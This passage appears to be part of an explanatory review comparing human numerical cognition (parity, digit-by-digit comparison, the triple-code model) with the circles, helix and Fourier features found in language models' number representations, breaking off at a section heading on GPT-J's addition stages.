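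Murphy and colleagues repeated the study with 16 researchers and graduate students. On each trial, participants saw three digits and chose which of two was more similar to the third. The resulting map again reflected size and parity. Straight lines could separate the powers of two, the primes and zero from the other digits, but powers of three did not stand out. The instructions had mentioned odd and even numbers, primes and multiples of three, which may have prompted some of these choices.

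They then compared undergraduates with graduate students in mathematics and computer science. To measure how clearly a property appeared in each group's map, they trained a classifier on the positions of eight of the digits from 1 to 9, tested it on the remaining digit, and repeated this for every digit. The table shows the percentage of digits it classified correctly. The last two rows are for new participants who were told to ignore size.

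| Group | Size | Parity | Primes | Multiples of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 undergraduates | 77 | 0 | 33 | 33 |
| 9 graduate students | 44 | 77 | 66 | 44 |
| 23 undergraduates, ignoring size | 88 | 100 | not stated | not stated |
| 8 graduate students, ignoring size | 66 | 88 | 66 | 100 |

The score of 0 for parity can arise when a classifier has no useful information. Holding out an even digit leaves five odd digits and three even ones, so such a classifier tends to call the missing digit odd. Small differences in the table mean little, because each digit is worth 11 percentage points and the graduate groups were tiny. The clearest result is that undergraduates used size without being told to ignore it. When they were told to ignore it, they separated odd from even perfectly, but size still affected their judgements.

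People can also treat numbers as similar because of their relation to ten. In one experiment, participants saw a number that satisfied an unknown rule and estimated how likely other numbers were to satisfy it too. After seeing 60, they rated 50 slightly higher than 51, although 51 is closer. They also rated 63 higher than 43, so magnitude still mattered. People also link numbers to concepts outside arithmetic. *Cortical Localization and Dynamics of Elementary Mathematical Concepts* reports that people rating mathematical terms connected "three" with "third" and "triangle".

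### What children notice first

Kevin Miller and Rochel Gelman (1983) gave children and adults a similar task with sets of three numbers. Murphy and colleagues report that kindergarteners and third graders grouped the numbers only by size, while sixth graders and adults also used parity. In a later study by Berch and colleagues, children used parity reliably from fourth grade on.

Western children usually learn to tell odd from even in about their first two years of school, according to *Measuring spontaneous and automatic processing of magnitude and parity information*. The third graders had therefore probably already learned about odd and even numbers, but this did not affect which numbers seemed alike to them.

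In adulthood, people also begin to use properties such as shared factors, which would make 6 and 9 more alike because 3 divides both. In *A new similarity measure to reveal individual differences and growth*, Jansen, Foushee and Griffiths (2018) extended the task to two sets of ten numbers chosen to include squares, primes and other types. People grouped the numbers differently from one another, and their groupings did not necessarily match what they could explain about those properties. In *Similarity judgments determine consistency of implicit number conceptions across ages*, Jansen and Foushee (2020) tested 48 pupils in grades 3 to 7. They found that size was still the most pervasive feature, although the properties pupils attended to differed with their mathematics test scores.

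These results fit the idea that people represent size first and learn the other properties of numbers through education. Murphy and colleagues note that researchers can connect size with abilities that infants and animals have, but that it is harder to see how parity or primeness could develop from a sense of quantity.

### Odd, even and the last digit

To tell whether 358 is even, a person needs only the 8, because tens and hundreds are always even. Dehaene and colleagues argued in the 1990s that people remember which digits are odd and which are even, rather than dividing the number by two and checking for a remainder. Division should take longer for larger numbers, but they did not find that larger numbers took longer to judge.

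Heubner, Cipora and colleagues (2018), in *A Mental Odd-Even Continuum Account*, had 110 native speakers of English, German or Polish judge the parity of spoken numbers from 20 to 99. German puts the units first (25 is "five-and-twenty"), so a German speaker can start to respond before hearing the tens. The German speakers were the fastest.

Each step up in the tens digit slowed responses by about 10 milliseconds for English speakers and 15 for Polish speakers, which seems to favour halving. But the tens digit had no detectable effect on German speakers, who could not have ignored it if they were halving the whole number. They may still have been halving the last digit, but this is good evidence that the last digit can be enough to tell whether a number is odd or even.

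However, the tens digit can interfere with judging whether a number is odd or even. Averaged over all three languages, people identified odd numbers about 11 milliseconds faster when the tens digit was also odd, as in 73, than when it was even, as in 45. Even numbers showed no such effect. The effect was not reliable among German speakers alone, as would be expected if they could respond before hearing the tens, but it did not differ significantly between the language groups.

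Heubner and colleagues mainly studied whether some numbers are better examples of odd or even than others. Earlier experiments with single digits had hinted that they are. People were unusually slow to classify 6, the only even digit apart from 0 that is not a power of two, and slower with 1 and 9 than with the primes 3, 5 and 7. Heubner and colleagues proposed a continuum on which numbers that are easy to divide seem more even and primes seem more odd. They expected people to classify the best examples fastest.

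The results for even numbers partly supported this. People responded 11 milliseconds faster to multiples of four and 12 milliseconds faster to squares, after the analysis controlled for size and word frequency. By this measure, 64 is "more even" than 62. But people responded 15 milliseconds slower to even numbers from the multiplication tables, against the prediction, and 24 milliseconds slower to odd primes. A competing explanation is that people process "odd" more slowly because it is the less basic word of the pair. This could account for the slow responses to primes, but not for the even slower responses to odd multiples of five.

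The evidence for this continuum is weak because only English speakers clearly showed the advantage for multiples of four, and the range contains just two even squares, 36 and 64. Better evidence supports the more modest claim that some numbers are easier to classify than others. People gave the wrong answer only about 6 per cent of the time, and the difference in ease doesn't mean they believe 62 is less even than 64.

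Kantamneni and Tegmark connect the two most familiar repeating properties of whole numbers, parity and the last digit, with the circles of period 2 and 10 that they found in a language model. People may also group numbers by fives. Heubner and colleagues cite comparison and addition experiments in which performance showed traces of this grouping, which researchers connect with counting on the fingers of one hand. But a circle of period 2 puts 62 and 64 at the same point, while people's response times depend on more than parity.

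### Comparing numbers digit by digit

People also separate the digits of a number when judging its size. The tens digits are enough to show that 57 is larger than 42 and that 62 is larger than 47. The numbers in each pair differ by 15, so someone who placed each number as a whole on an evenly spaced line should find the two comparisons equally easy.

Nuerk, Weger and Willmes (2001) found that people compare two-digit numbers more slowly and make more errors when the tens and units conflict, a result known as the unit-decade compatibility effect. For example, 57 has a larger tens digit and a larger units digit than 42, but 62 has a larger tens digit and a smaller units digit than 47. Neither a linear nor a compressed number line can explain the effect, because, as *Attention allows the SNARC effect to operate on multiple number lines* explains, the experimenters matched the two types of pair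 on both linear and logarithmic distance. The example pairs here match only on linear distance, and a compressed line would make 47 and 62 slightly harder to compare because their ratio is 1.32, while that of 42 and 57 is 1.36.

The effect shows that people process the units even when they don't need them. It also depends on how useful the units are elsewhere in the experiment. *Cognitive control in number processing* describes work by Huber and colleagues in which the effect grew as they added more pairs that differ only in the units, such as 53 and 58. People seem to adjust how much attention they give to each digit.

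Longer numbers produce similar conflicts. *On the limits of language influences on numerical cognition* reports an experiment with three-digit numbers in which German and English speakers responded 14 milliseconds faster when the tens agreed with the hundreds, and 27 milliseconds faster when the units did. The units' greater influence is surprising because they contribute least to the size of the number. *Age-related effects in magnitude and place-value processing* reports these conflicts in four-digit numbers too.

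People may still represent 47 as a whole. *Sex Differences in Number Magnitude Processing Strategies Are Mediated by Spatial Navigation* describes a hybrid account in which people process the whole number and its separate digits at the same time. The distance effect for two-digit numbers does not establish that people process the whole number, because comparing the tens digits alone would produce a similar effect. Numbers that are far apart usually have tens digits that are far apart.

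The words for numbers also affect how people compare them. The effect tends to be larger in languages that name the units first, although Göbel, Shiron and colleagues (2026), in *Number comparison in bilinguals is not affected by their second language*, found no significant difference between people who spoke only German and those who also spoke English. French allows a more precise test because it counts partly in twenties. The French for 71 is "sixty-eleven" and for 85 is "four-twenties-five". Each digit of 71 is smaller than the matching digit of 85, but the words conflict because sixty is less than eighty while eleven is greater than five. Janssen, Knops and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Whisper Their Names*, found that conflicts between digits and conflicts between words both affected how 60 French speakers compared numbers.

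People represent the last digit of a number separately, and that digit repeats every ten numbers, so the human code is periodic in that limited sense. But the compatibility effect is better evidence for a short number line for each digit than for a circle. When people compare 47 and 62, the units conflict with the tens because 7 is larger than 2, so people must be treating the units as ordered sizes, with 0 at one end and 9 at the other. On the digit circles that Levy and Geva propose for language models, 9 is next to 0 and no digit is the largest.

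### Three codes for one number

In 1992, Dehaene proposed the triple-code model, which combines several of these findings. In this model, people represent a number in three forms and translate between them as the task requires. *The role of the intraparietal sulcus in numeracy* describes what each form does and where in the brain it is thought to be.

The first is a visual code for written digits, in the lower part of the visual system on both sides of the brain. People use it to read and write numerals, to calculate with multi-digit numbers and to judge whether a number is odd or even. The second is a verbal code, which stores numbers as words in the language areas of the left hemisphere. People use it to count and to recall facts such as the multiplication tables. The third is an analogue code for magnitude, in and around the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe. People use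 it to compare and estimate quantities. The mental number line belongs to this code.

*Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* (2025) calls the triple-code model the prevailing theory of numerical processing. For a comparison with language models, its weakest point is the assumption that people use the analogue code to compare digits, which Krajcsi and colleagues dispute. The model also oversimplifies parity. *On the neuro-cognitive foundations of basic auditory number processing* explains that Dehaene and Cohen linked parity to the digit code partly because of where one patient's brain was injured. Later scalp recordings of electrical activity supported the link most strongly for ordinary digits, but other researchers have proposed a second route to parity through language.

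If the model is even roughly right, there is no single number that is closest to 47 for a person. The closest numbers are 46 and 48 in the analogue code, but 57 is as close as 48 in the digit code.

### Looking for repeating codes in the brain

The number neurons that Nieder and Miller found in monkeys each respond most strongly to a single number, whereas a neuron with a periodic code would respond to, say, 7, 17 and 27 but not to the numbers between them. *Population coding for visual and auditory quantity in human numerotopic maps* describes the same kind of single-peaked tuning in people, for one to five dots, and *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* describes it in crows. *Sensorimotor transformation of number in the primate parietal cortex* reports a recent experiment in which monkeys saw dots or signs and made the matching number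 of hand movements. In that experiment, 85 of 247 parietal neurons responded to number regardless of format, and they also fired less as the distance from their preferred number increased.

Valério, Debray and colleagues (2026), in *A cortical semantic map integrates fractions and integers in the human brain*, used a high-resolution brain scanner to look for a map of written numbers. Twenty adults saw the whole numbers 0 to 5 and six fractions between 1/4 and 5/2, and judged whether each was larger or smaller than the one before. The strongest pattern in the brain activity separated fractions from whole numbers, and the second strongest put all twelve in nearly perfect order of size. In part of the parietal lobe, neighbouring patches of cortex responded most strongly to neighbouring numbers, whether these were fractions or whole numbers. Valério and colleagues accept that the task probably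 influenced the result, because it required people to think about size.

These studies provide good evidence for a code ordered by magnitude but very little against a periodic one. A cell whose response repeated every ten numbers would show a single peak in any experiment that stopped at five. A cell that responded to odd numbers could have shown up in the responses to 1, 3 and 5, but Valério and colleagues did not include parity in their analysis. They also fitted the response of each small volume of brain tissue with a curve that has only one peak.

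The brain uses a repeating code for space. Grid cells in the entorhinal cortex fire whenever an animal is at one of many places that form a triangular lattice. Scanners can't detect single cells, so researchers look for activity that rises and falls six times as the direction of movement turns through a full circle. Researchers have reported this signal in people imagining movement and in people following gradual changes in pictures or smells. The result closest to number comes from *Grid-like entorhinal representation of an abstract value space during prospective decision making*, in which people followed changing values along paths in 36 directions through a two-dimensional space.

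That result is only distantly related to the circles in language models. The test requires two dimensions, so it can't be applied to a number line without adding a second quantity. The signal is also hard to interpret. *Quantitative modeling of the emergence of macroscopic grid-like representations* notes that it is still unclear how grid cells would produce the signal, and that its strength depends considerably on the path a person takes.

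People readily use a number's last digit and parity, which language models represent on circles. There is no evidence yet that people also place numbers on circles to do this, and no published study seems to have directly tested whether the human brain represents numbers periodically.

A direct test would also be difficult with written numbers. If the brain's response to 47 were more like its response to 57 than to 48, the reason might only be that 47 and 57 end in the same printed shape. Spoken numbers would have the same problem, because "forty-seven" and "fifty-seven" end in the same word. Groups of dots would avoid this problem, but people can't tell 47 dots from 48 without counting.

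## What are the circles and the helix found in language models?

Researchers first found numbers arranged in circles in networks far smaller than a language model. In 2022 and 2023, several groups trained small transformers on modular addition, in which sums wrap around. Kantamneni and Tegmark credit Liu and colleagues with discovering in 2022 that these networks learn to solve new sums when they represent numbers on a circle, and Nanda and colleagues with explaining in 2023 how such a network adds by combining angles.

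A circle suits modular addition because the numbers return to zero after the largest one. The numbers in ordinary text don't do this, since 100 comes after 99, so there was less reason to expect circles in models that had learned from text.

### Finding waves in number vectors

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, looked for repeating patterns in GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI model with a single token for every number up to 520. When the embeddings of 0 to 520 are in order, each entry of the vector forms a series of 521 values, which can be plotted against the number as a sound is plotted against time.

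A Fourier transform measures how much of each possible wave such a series contains. It multiplies the series by a wave of a chosen period and adds up the products. If the series rises and falls in step with the wave, most of the products are positive and the total is large. Otherwise the positive and negative products mostly cancel. For N numbers with embeddings e(0) to e(N − 1), the result for a wave of period T is

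F(T) = (1/√N) Σ e(n) · [cos(2πn/T) − i sin(2πn/T)],

where the sum runs over all the numbers n. The formula includes a sine because the series may peak at a different point from the cosine, and the imaginary unit i keeps the two totals apart. The power at period T is the squared size of F(T), added up over every entry of the vector. A peak is a period with much more power than its neighbours, and researchers call the matching components of the vector Fourier features.

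Suppose one entry of each number's vector is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. A cosine of period 2 has the same values, so multiplying the entry by the cosine gives 1 for every number, and the sum of these products is as large as it can be. A peak at period 2 therefore means that the vectors of even and odd numbers differ on average. A peak at period 10 means that the average vector depends on the last digit, and a peak at period 5 means that it depends on the remainder after division by 5, which is the same for 2 and 7.

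Fu and colleagues give an exact formula relating Fourier power to remainders. They group the vectors of N numbers by each number's remainder after division by T. If T divides N, the Fourier power at the periods T, T/2, T/3 and so on adds up to N times the average squared distance of the group averages from the overall average. Their LSTM results show that a peak in this power does not guarantee that a probe can read the remainder from a single number's vector.

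In GPT-2-XL, Zhou and colleagues found peaks at periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. All four could come from the last digit alone, because any pattern that depends only on the last digit is a sum of waves with periods of 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2 (10 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5). Even a model that gave each last digit its own arbitrary vector could produce these peaks, although it would probably also have one at 3.33, which is not among the four.

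Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the waves matter for addition. They trained GPT-2-XL further on addition until it got 99.7 per cent of new sums right, then removed some of the waves from the output of every layer. Accuracy fell to 5.9 per cent without the waves longer than about ten numbers, and to 27.1 per cent without the shorter ones. The errors fit what each wave can represent. When they removed only the long waves from one type of component, answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but still had the right last digit. When they removed only the short waves from another type, answers were off by less than 6.

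Fu and colleagues have since found the same peaks in every pretrained model they examined, including much newer and larger ones such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3. They also found the peaks in non-transformer models such as Mamba, and in GloVe and FastText, older methods that give each word one fixed vector.

### From circles to a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (February 2025) began with GPT-J's hidden states for the numbers 0 to 360. They used the states after the first layer because earlier work had found that this layer matters for numerical tasks. A Fourier transform again showed peaks at 2, 5 and 10.

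They then measured the distances between the hidden states of 0 to 99. These rose and fell with a period of 10, but overall they kept growing as the numbers got further apart. Circles alone would not produce this growth, because positions on a circle eventually come back to where they started. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore added a straight line and modelled the hidden state of a number a as

h(a) = C · B(a), with
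B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)].

B(a) is a list of nine values that depend only on the number a. C is a matrix with nine columns, each a direction in the model's space of 4,096 dimensions. As a increases, the hidden state moves steadily along the first direction and back and forth along the other eight. An ordinary helix, the shape of a spring, combines a line with one circle, while the generalised helix combines a line with four circles.

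| Part of B(a) | 47 | 48 | 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 47 | 48 | 57 |
| Period 2, cosine | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Period 5, cosine and sine | −0.81, 0.59 | −0.81, −0.59 | −0.81, 0.59 |
| Period 10, cosine and sine | −0.31, −0.95 | 0.31, −0.95 | −0.31, −0.95 |
| Period 100, cosine and sine | −0.98, 0.19 | −0.99, 0.13 | −0.90, −0.43 |

The table omits the sine of period 2, which is zero for every whole number. The "circle" of period 2 is therefore two points, one for even numbers and one for odd numbers. The values for 47 and 57 differ only on the line and on the largest circle.

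Kantamneni and Tegmark used principal component analysis to reduce the hidden states for the numbers 0 to 99 to 100 dimensions. They then used linear regression to find the C that brings C · B(a) as close as possible to these reduced states. They tried every combination of the four periods, from a single circle to all four.

The nine directions were mostly at right angles to each other, as they should be in a helix, but the direction of the line was similar to that of the sine of period 100. This sine completes one full cycle between 0 and 99 and correlates with the number at −0.78, so regression cannot easily separate the two. The split between the line and the largest circle is therefore less certain than it appears in the formula.

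Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested whether the circle of period 100 is a continuous path or just a convenient description of separate points. They fitted the circle without any of the numbers that end in 3, then looked at where those numbers fell on it. Each was roughly in its expected position. For example, 93 fell between 89 and 95.

### Does the model use the helix?

A good fit shows only that the hidden states have roughly this shape. To test whether GPT-J uses it, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched fitted helices into the model's runs. For example, they would patch the helix for 36 into the run on 12 + 59 and measure how much the logit of 95, the answer to 36 + 59, rose. A logit is the raw score a model gives each possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. They averaged the rise over 100 pairs of sums, using only sums the model could solve.

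They compared the helix with four alternatives. The first was the whole hidden state for the right number, which shows how large the effect can be. The second kept only the first principal components of that state, using as many as the helix has terms. The third used the circles without the line, and the fourth used a polynomial (terms a, a², a³ and so on). The table shows the best result at any layer of GPT-J, for addition and five other tasks.

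| Task | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 | 8.34 |
| a − 23 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 | 7.45 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 5.48 |
| a × 1.5 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 | 7.86 |
| a mod 2 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 | 6.70 |

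For addition, the helix had 86 per cent of the effect of the whole hidden state, compared with 74 per cent for the principal components. This is a strong result because the principal components are computed from the hidden states and can take any value for each number, whereas the nine values in the helix come from a formula that does not depend on the model.

The polynomial had only 37 per cent of the effect. With nine powers of a, it can fit almost any smooth path between 0 and 99, including a compressed number line or one turn of the largest circle, but it can't fit a wave that repeats every ten numbers or fewer. This is good evidence that GPT-J needs these short waves for addition, and that a number line would not be enough, however it was spaced.

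The line adds little, since the circles alone had 82 per cent of the effect. Magnitude may still matter for addition, because the circle of period 100 also gives a number's rough size when all the numbers are below 100. That circle was the most effective single circle in Pythia-6.9B, an open model of similar size that got 77.2 per cent of the sums right. The best combinations then added the circles of period 10, 5 and 2, in that order.

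Kantamneni and Tegmark also checked that the formula wasn't so flexible that it would fit any data. When they assigned the numbers to the hidden states in random order and fitted the helix again, patching it in had no effect. When they fitted it to 80 per cent of the numbers and patched in the rest, it still did better than principal components. Removing the helix directions from the hidden state damaged addition about as much as removing the whole state, so addition seems to depend on those directions. The patching results were similar for the second number in the sum, and in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

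### Where the helix falls short

The helix did worse than principal components on three of the six tasks: division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. The gap was widest for multiplication, where the helix had 66 per cent of the effect of the whole hidden state and the principal components had 85 per cent. For division by 5, the polynomial did as well as the helix, which makes sense if the answer depends mostly on the number's size. Solving x − a = 0 only requires the model to repeat a, yet both the helix and the principal components fell well short of the whole hidden state, so the state must contain information that helps to identify a number and that neither captures. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use a helix for addition but may use additional structure for other tasks.

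Another limit is that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix only to numbers below 100. GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers in a different region of its space, since the first principal component jumps at 100. Numbers below 100 go round the circle of period 100 only once, so the fit can't show whether 147 returns to the position of 47, as a period of 100 would imply. Kantamneni and Tegmark included this period partly because it had considerable power in the Fourier transform and partly because people write numbers in base ten.

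The peak at period 2 is also fragile. It appeared when Kantamneni and Tegmark analysed the 360 numbers from 0 to 359, but not when they added one more. A standard Fourier transform of 361 numbers tests only waves that complete a whole number of cycles in 361 steps, which a wave of period 2 does not. This would spread the peak over neighbouring periods, although it may not fully explain why the peak disappeared. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept this as a limitation of their Fourier analysis, but they keep period 2 because it had an effect in the patching tests and because individual neurons respond to it.

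### One circle for each digit

Levy and Geva reached a related result by a different route. They trained linear probes to place each digit of a number on its own circle. For a digit t in base b, the probe is a matrix P with two rows, which they chose to make P · h as close as possible to

[cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b)]

for each hidden state h. The angle of the resulting point gives the digit. They fitted a separate probe for every digit at every layer, using 1,800 of the numbers from 1 to 2,000, and tested the probes on the other 200.

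The base-10 probes averaged 92 per cent accuracy in Mistral 7B and 91 per cent in Llama 3 8B, excluding the first few layers. They made no errors in Mistral's best layer. Probes for other bases rarely got more than 20 per cent of numbers right. Base 5 was better than most, perhaps because a number's last digit in base 5 is its remainder after division by 5, which a circle of period 5 would give directly. The base-2,000 probes, which treat the whole number as one position on a very large circle, were right less than 1 per cent of the time.

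A digit code is less surprising in Mistral, which uses one token per digit. But the result was almost the same in Llama 3, where 347 is a single token rather than three. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in Gemma, which also uses one token per digit. The digits formed clear clusters, which lay in a circle in the deeper layers. In Llama 3, probes that Levy and Geva had trained only on numerals also decoded number words from "zero" to "fifty", with 68.6 per cent accuracy in the best layer, so the circles do not just reflect how numerals are written.

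This digit code is close to the helix. The last digit of a number is its remainder after division by 10, so the units circle and the circle of period 10 are the same. The tens circle resembles the circle of period 100, except that positions on it change in jumps. On the tens circle, all the numbers from 40 to 49 are at 144 degrees, and 50 is at 180 degrees. On the circle of period 100, the position advances by 3.6 degrees with every number, so 47 is at 169.2 degrees, most of the way from 40 to 50. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe decimal digits as a generalised helix with periods of 10, 100 and so on.

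High accuracy from Levy and Geva's probes cannot show whether a model's tens circle is continuous or moves in jumps, because a linear probe can rotate a circle as it reads it. If the probe turns a continuous circle of period 100 back by 16.2 degrees, every number from 0 to 99 ends up closest to its own tens digit. The two kinds of circle differ in the angle between 49 and 50, which is 3.6 degrees if the circle is continuous and 36 degrees if it moves in jumps. The probe's errors should also differ, because numbers that end in 0 or 9 lie closest to the boundary between two tens digits on a continuous circle and should be misread most often.

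The digit circles do not explain the Fourier peaks at periods 2 and 5. Ten equally spaced positions on a single circle produce a peak only at period 10, so the other two peaks must come from something else in the vector. Together, the circles of period 2 and 5 repeat information already in the circle of period 10. For example, a number that is odd and leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5 must end in 7. The repetition could still make neighbouring numbers, such as 47 and 48, easier to distinguish when a model's vectors are noisy, because they are 36 degrees apart on the circle of period 10, 72 degrees apart on that of period 5, and on opposite sides of that of period 2.

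Levy and Geva's edits produced the exact intended number in 10 to 15 per cent of cases. To shift a digit by 5, they reversed the hidden state's position on one circle and then multiplied it by 19. They chose the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number, in case the model also represented the number in other forms that would outweigh a smaller change. An edit this large puts the hidden state well outside its normal range, which makes the many near misses hard to interpret.

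### The same waves in different models

Earlier attempts to read a number's exact value from a model had low accuracy, which suggested that models represent numbers imprecisely. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, argue that the probes used to read the values caused the errors. They compared four probes, based on an evenly spaced line, a logarithmic line, binary digits and a set of waves. Each number from 0 to 999 has only one embedding, so they tested each probe on numbers left out of its training. The wave probe was the most accurate, and was close to perfect in most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models they tested.

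In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) used representational similarity analysis to measure how closely number embeddings match between models. They compared every pair among eight models from the same three families. In every pair, the distances between numbers matched more closely than the distances between 1,000 other tokens chosen at random, although some of the Phi models were less similar to the rest.

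Štefánik and colleagues then listed the strongest Fourier frequencies in each model. The top 63 were the same in all eight models, but this is less striking because they chose 63 as the largest number at which agreement was still perfect. Their comparison with random tokens is also a fairly easy test to pass, since those tokens have no natural order in which a wave could appear. Still, the models could have agreed on far fewer frequencies, and the three model families come from different developers.

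Štefánik and colleagues call the representations "almost perfectly universal" and broadly interchangeable. Between models, this means that the number embeddings have the same pattern of similarities and the same main waves. They did not test whether a model could still add using another model's number embeddings. The direct evidence of interchangeability comes from different layers of the same model. A probe trained on one middle layer could usually read the numbers in another, and probes trained on all layers but one were close to 100 per cent accurate on the omitted layer in most cases. The first and last layers were the main exceptions.

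The probes in these tests were stricter than those of Kadlčík and colleagues. Each had a set of pure sine waves and learned only their periods, heights and starting points, along with a linear map from the hidden state to the waves. Štefánik and colleagues trained them on numbers in recipes, legal dates, medical codes and word problems. Accuracy on new numbers was above 90 per cent in most layers of the six models tested. These probes also worked on bare sums, but probes trained on bare sums did much worse on ordinary text. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that use only prompts like "36 + 59 =", including those of the helix.

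The waves can also encode the values of more than one token. A number such as 347,231 takes two tokens in Llama 3, and the hidden state at the second token contains both parts. In a small Llama model, the probes recovered the part of a number one token back with 99 per cent accuracy, but recovered almost nothing of the part five tokens back.

At least one model, OLMo 2 32B, is a clear exception to the claim of universality. Kadlčík and colleagues found little sign of waves in its embeddings, and the wave probe did badly on them, although smaller models in the same family had the usual pattern. Yet OLMo 2 32B got only 0.05 per cent of additions wrong, fewer than any other model they tested except Phi 4. It might form waves in its later layers, but it clearly does not need them in its embeddings to add accurately. Štefánik and colleagues left out models with more than 30 billion parameters,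 including this one, because they lacked the hardware.

### Correcting the waves

If models calculate with these waves, numbers that fit the pattern badly should cause errors. Kadlčík and colleagues tested this in the smallest Llama 3 model, where their probe misread only the embeddings of 0, 4, 977 and 999. They adjusted these four embeddings until the probe read them correctly, and changed nothing else in the model. The error rate fell from 17.6 to 13.0 per cent in additions that involved these numbers, and from 8.5 to 7.7 per cent in multiplications. Kadlčík and colleagues call the scale of this experiment anecdotal. Badly represented numbers also cannot explain most mistakes, because they appeared in only 41 per cent of the failed additions even in the model where they mattered most.

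Štefánik and colleagues intervened during the calculation instead. For each possible answer, they constructed an ideal vector that their probe would decode as that number. When a model was about to get a multiplication or division wrong, they blended its hidden state with the ideal vector for the correct answer. This corrected up to 30 per cent of multiplication errors and up to 42 per cent of division errors.

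These effects are larger than those Kadlčík and colleagues found, but the intervention gave the model the answer. It shows that the later layers can convert a number encoded as waves into the right token, but not that the model would have computed the answer itself if its waves had been cleaner. The reported figures also use whichever blending strength worked best for each layer and task. The repair of the four embeddings is better evidence that accurate waves improve arithmetic, because it corrected only how the numbers were represented and left the model to do the sum.

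## How do language models add, and how does that differ from people?

GPT-J represents 36 and 59 as positions on several circles and a line. To add them, it has to turn those two positions into the position of 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that it does this with the Clock algorithm, which adds the angles of the two numbers on each circle.

Other researchers describe addition in language models as a collection of simple rules, or as a rough estimate combined with an exact last digit. These accounts overlap despite their different names, and none of them matches the column addition that people learn at school.

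### Adding angles

Each step of 1 on a circle of period 10 is a turn of 36 degrees. The number 36 is therefore at 216 degrees, after three full turns, and 59 is at 324 degrees. These angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. The same procedure works on the other circles.

| Circle | Step | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
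| Period 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| Period 5 | 72° | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | divisible by 5 |
| Period 10 | 36° | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | ends in 5 |
| Period 100 | 3.6° | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | ends in 95 |

This procedure has no separate step for carrying the 1. On the circle of period 100, each ten takes up 36 degrees. The ones digits, 6 and 9, contribute 21.6 and 32.4 degrees, or 54 degrees together, which moves the total past the next ten.

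A network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, and not the angle itself. To add the angles x and y, it could use the formulas

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

On the circle of period 10, 36 has a cosine of −0.81 and a sine of −0.59, and 59 has a cosine of 0.81 and a sine of −0.59. The first formula gives −0.65 − 0.35 = −1 for the cosine of the sum, and the second gives 0 for its sine, so the sum is at 180 degrees.

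The angle-addition formulas multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. A transformer can easily add the two numbers' vectors, but that gives a different result. On the circle of period 10, the sum of the vectors for 36 and 59 points halfway between them, at 270 degrees. Doubling this angle gives the correct angle for the sum, 540 degrees. The Pizza algorithm found in some small networks works roughly like this. It fails for numbers on opposite sides of a circle, such as 1 and 6 on the circle of period 10, because their vectors cancel out and leave no direction to double.

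### Why several circles help

The circle of period 100 gives the whole answer in this example, but the other circles help when there is noise. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle of period 100, so noise that shifts the angle by more than 1.8 degrees produces the wrong number. On the circle of period 10, the last digit stays correct for shifts of up to 18 degrees. The circle of period 100 would need to be about ten times as large to put the same distance between neighbouring numbers.

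The network also has to choose an answer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains how small networks do this for modular addition. In effect, the network starts from the angle of a + b and winds back by the angle of each possible answer c. The right answer brings it back to zero and gets the highest score, but on a single circle the neighbouring answers score nearly as high. If four circles have equal weight, the score of c is the sum of cos(2π(a + b − c)/T) over the four periods. For 36 + 59, this gives:

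| Possible answer | Circle of period 100 only | Periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 94 or 96 | 0.998 | 1.12 |
| 90 or 100 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 85 or 105 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 195 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

The short circles lower the scores of 94 and 96, but they don't separate 95 from 85 or 105, which have the same last digit. On the circles, 195 scores exactly as high as 95, because the two numbers are 100 apart and 2, 5, 10 and 100 all divide 100, so they share a position on every circle. The line in the helix can separate them because they are far apart on it. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found neurons in GPT-J whose effect on the answer repeats every 200 numbers, which may give the model another way to distinguish sums below 100 from those above.

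A number line alone would be a poor way for a language model to add. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's vectors for 0 to 99, added the positions of two numbers on it, and checked whether the result was closest to the position of the right answer. For answers up to 100, this worked less than 20 per cent of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80 per cent of the time. The line accounted for 99.7 per cent of the variation, but over this range that still leaves a typical error of about 1.6 in each number. To give the right answer, the total must be off by less than 0.5.

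The test is preliminary, but it suggests why a model trained to predict exact answers might learn to use circles. A logarithmic line would be even less suitable for addition, because adding positions on it multiplies the numbers. For example, ln 36 + ln 59 = ln(36 × 59) = ln 2,124.

### The stages in GPT-J

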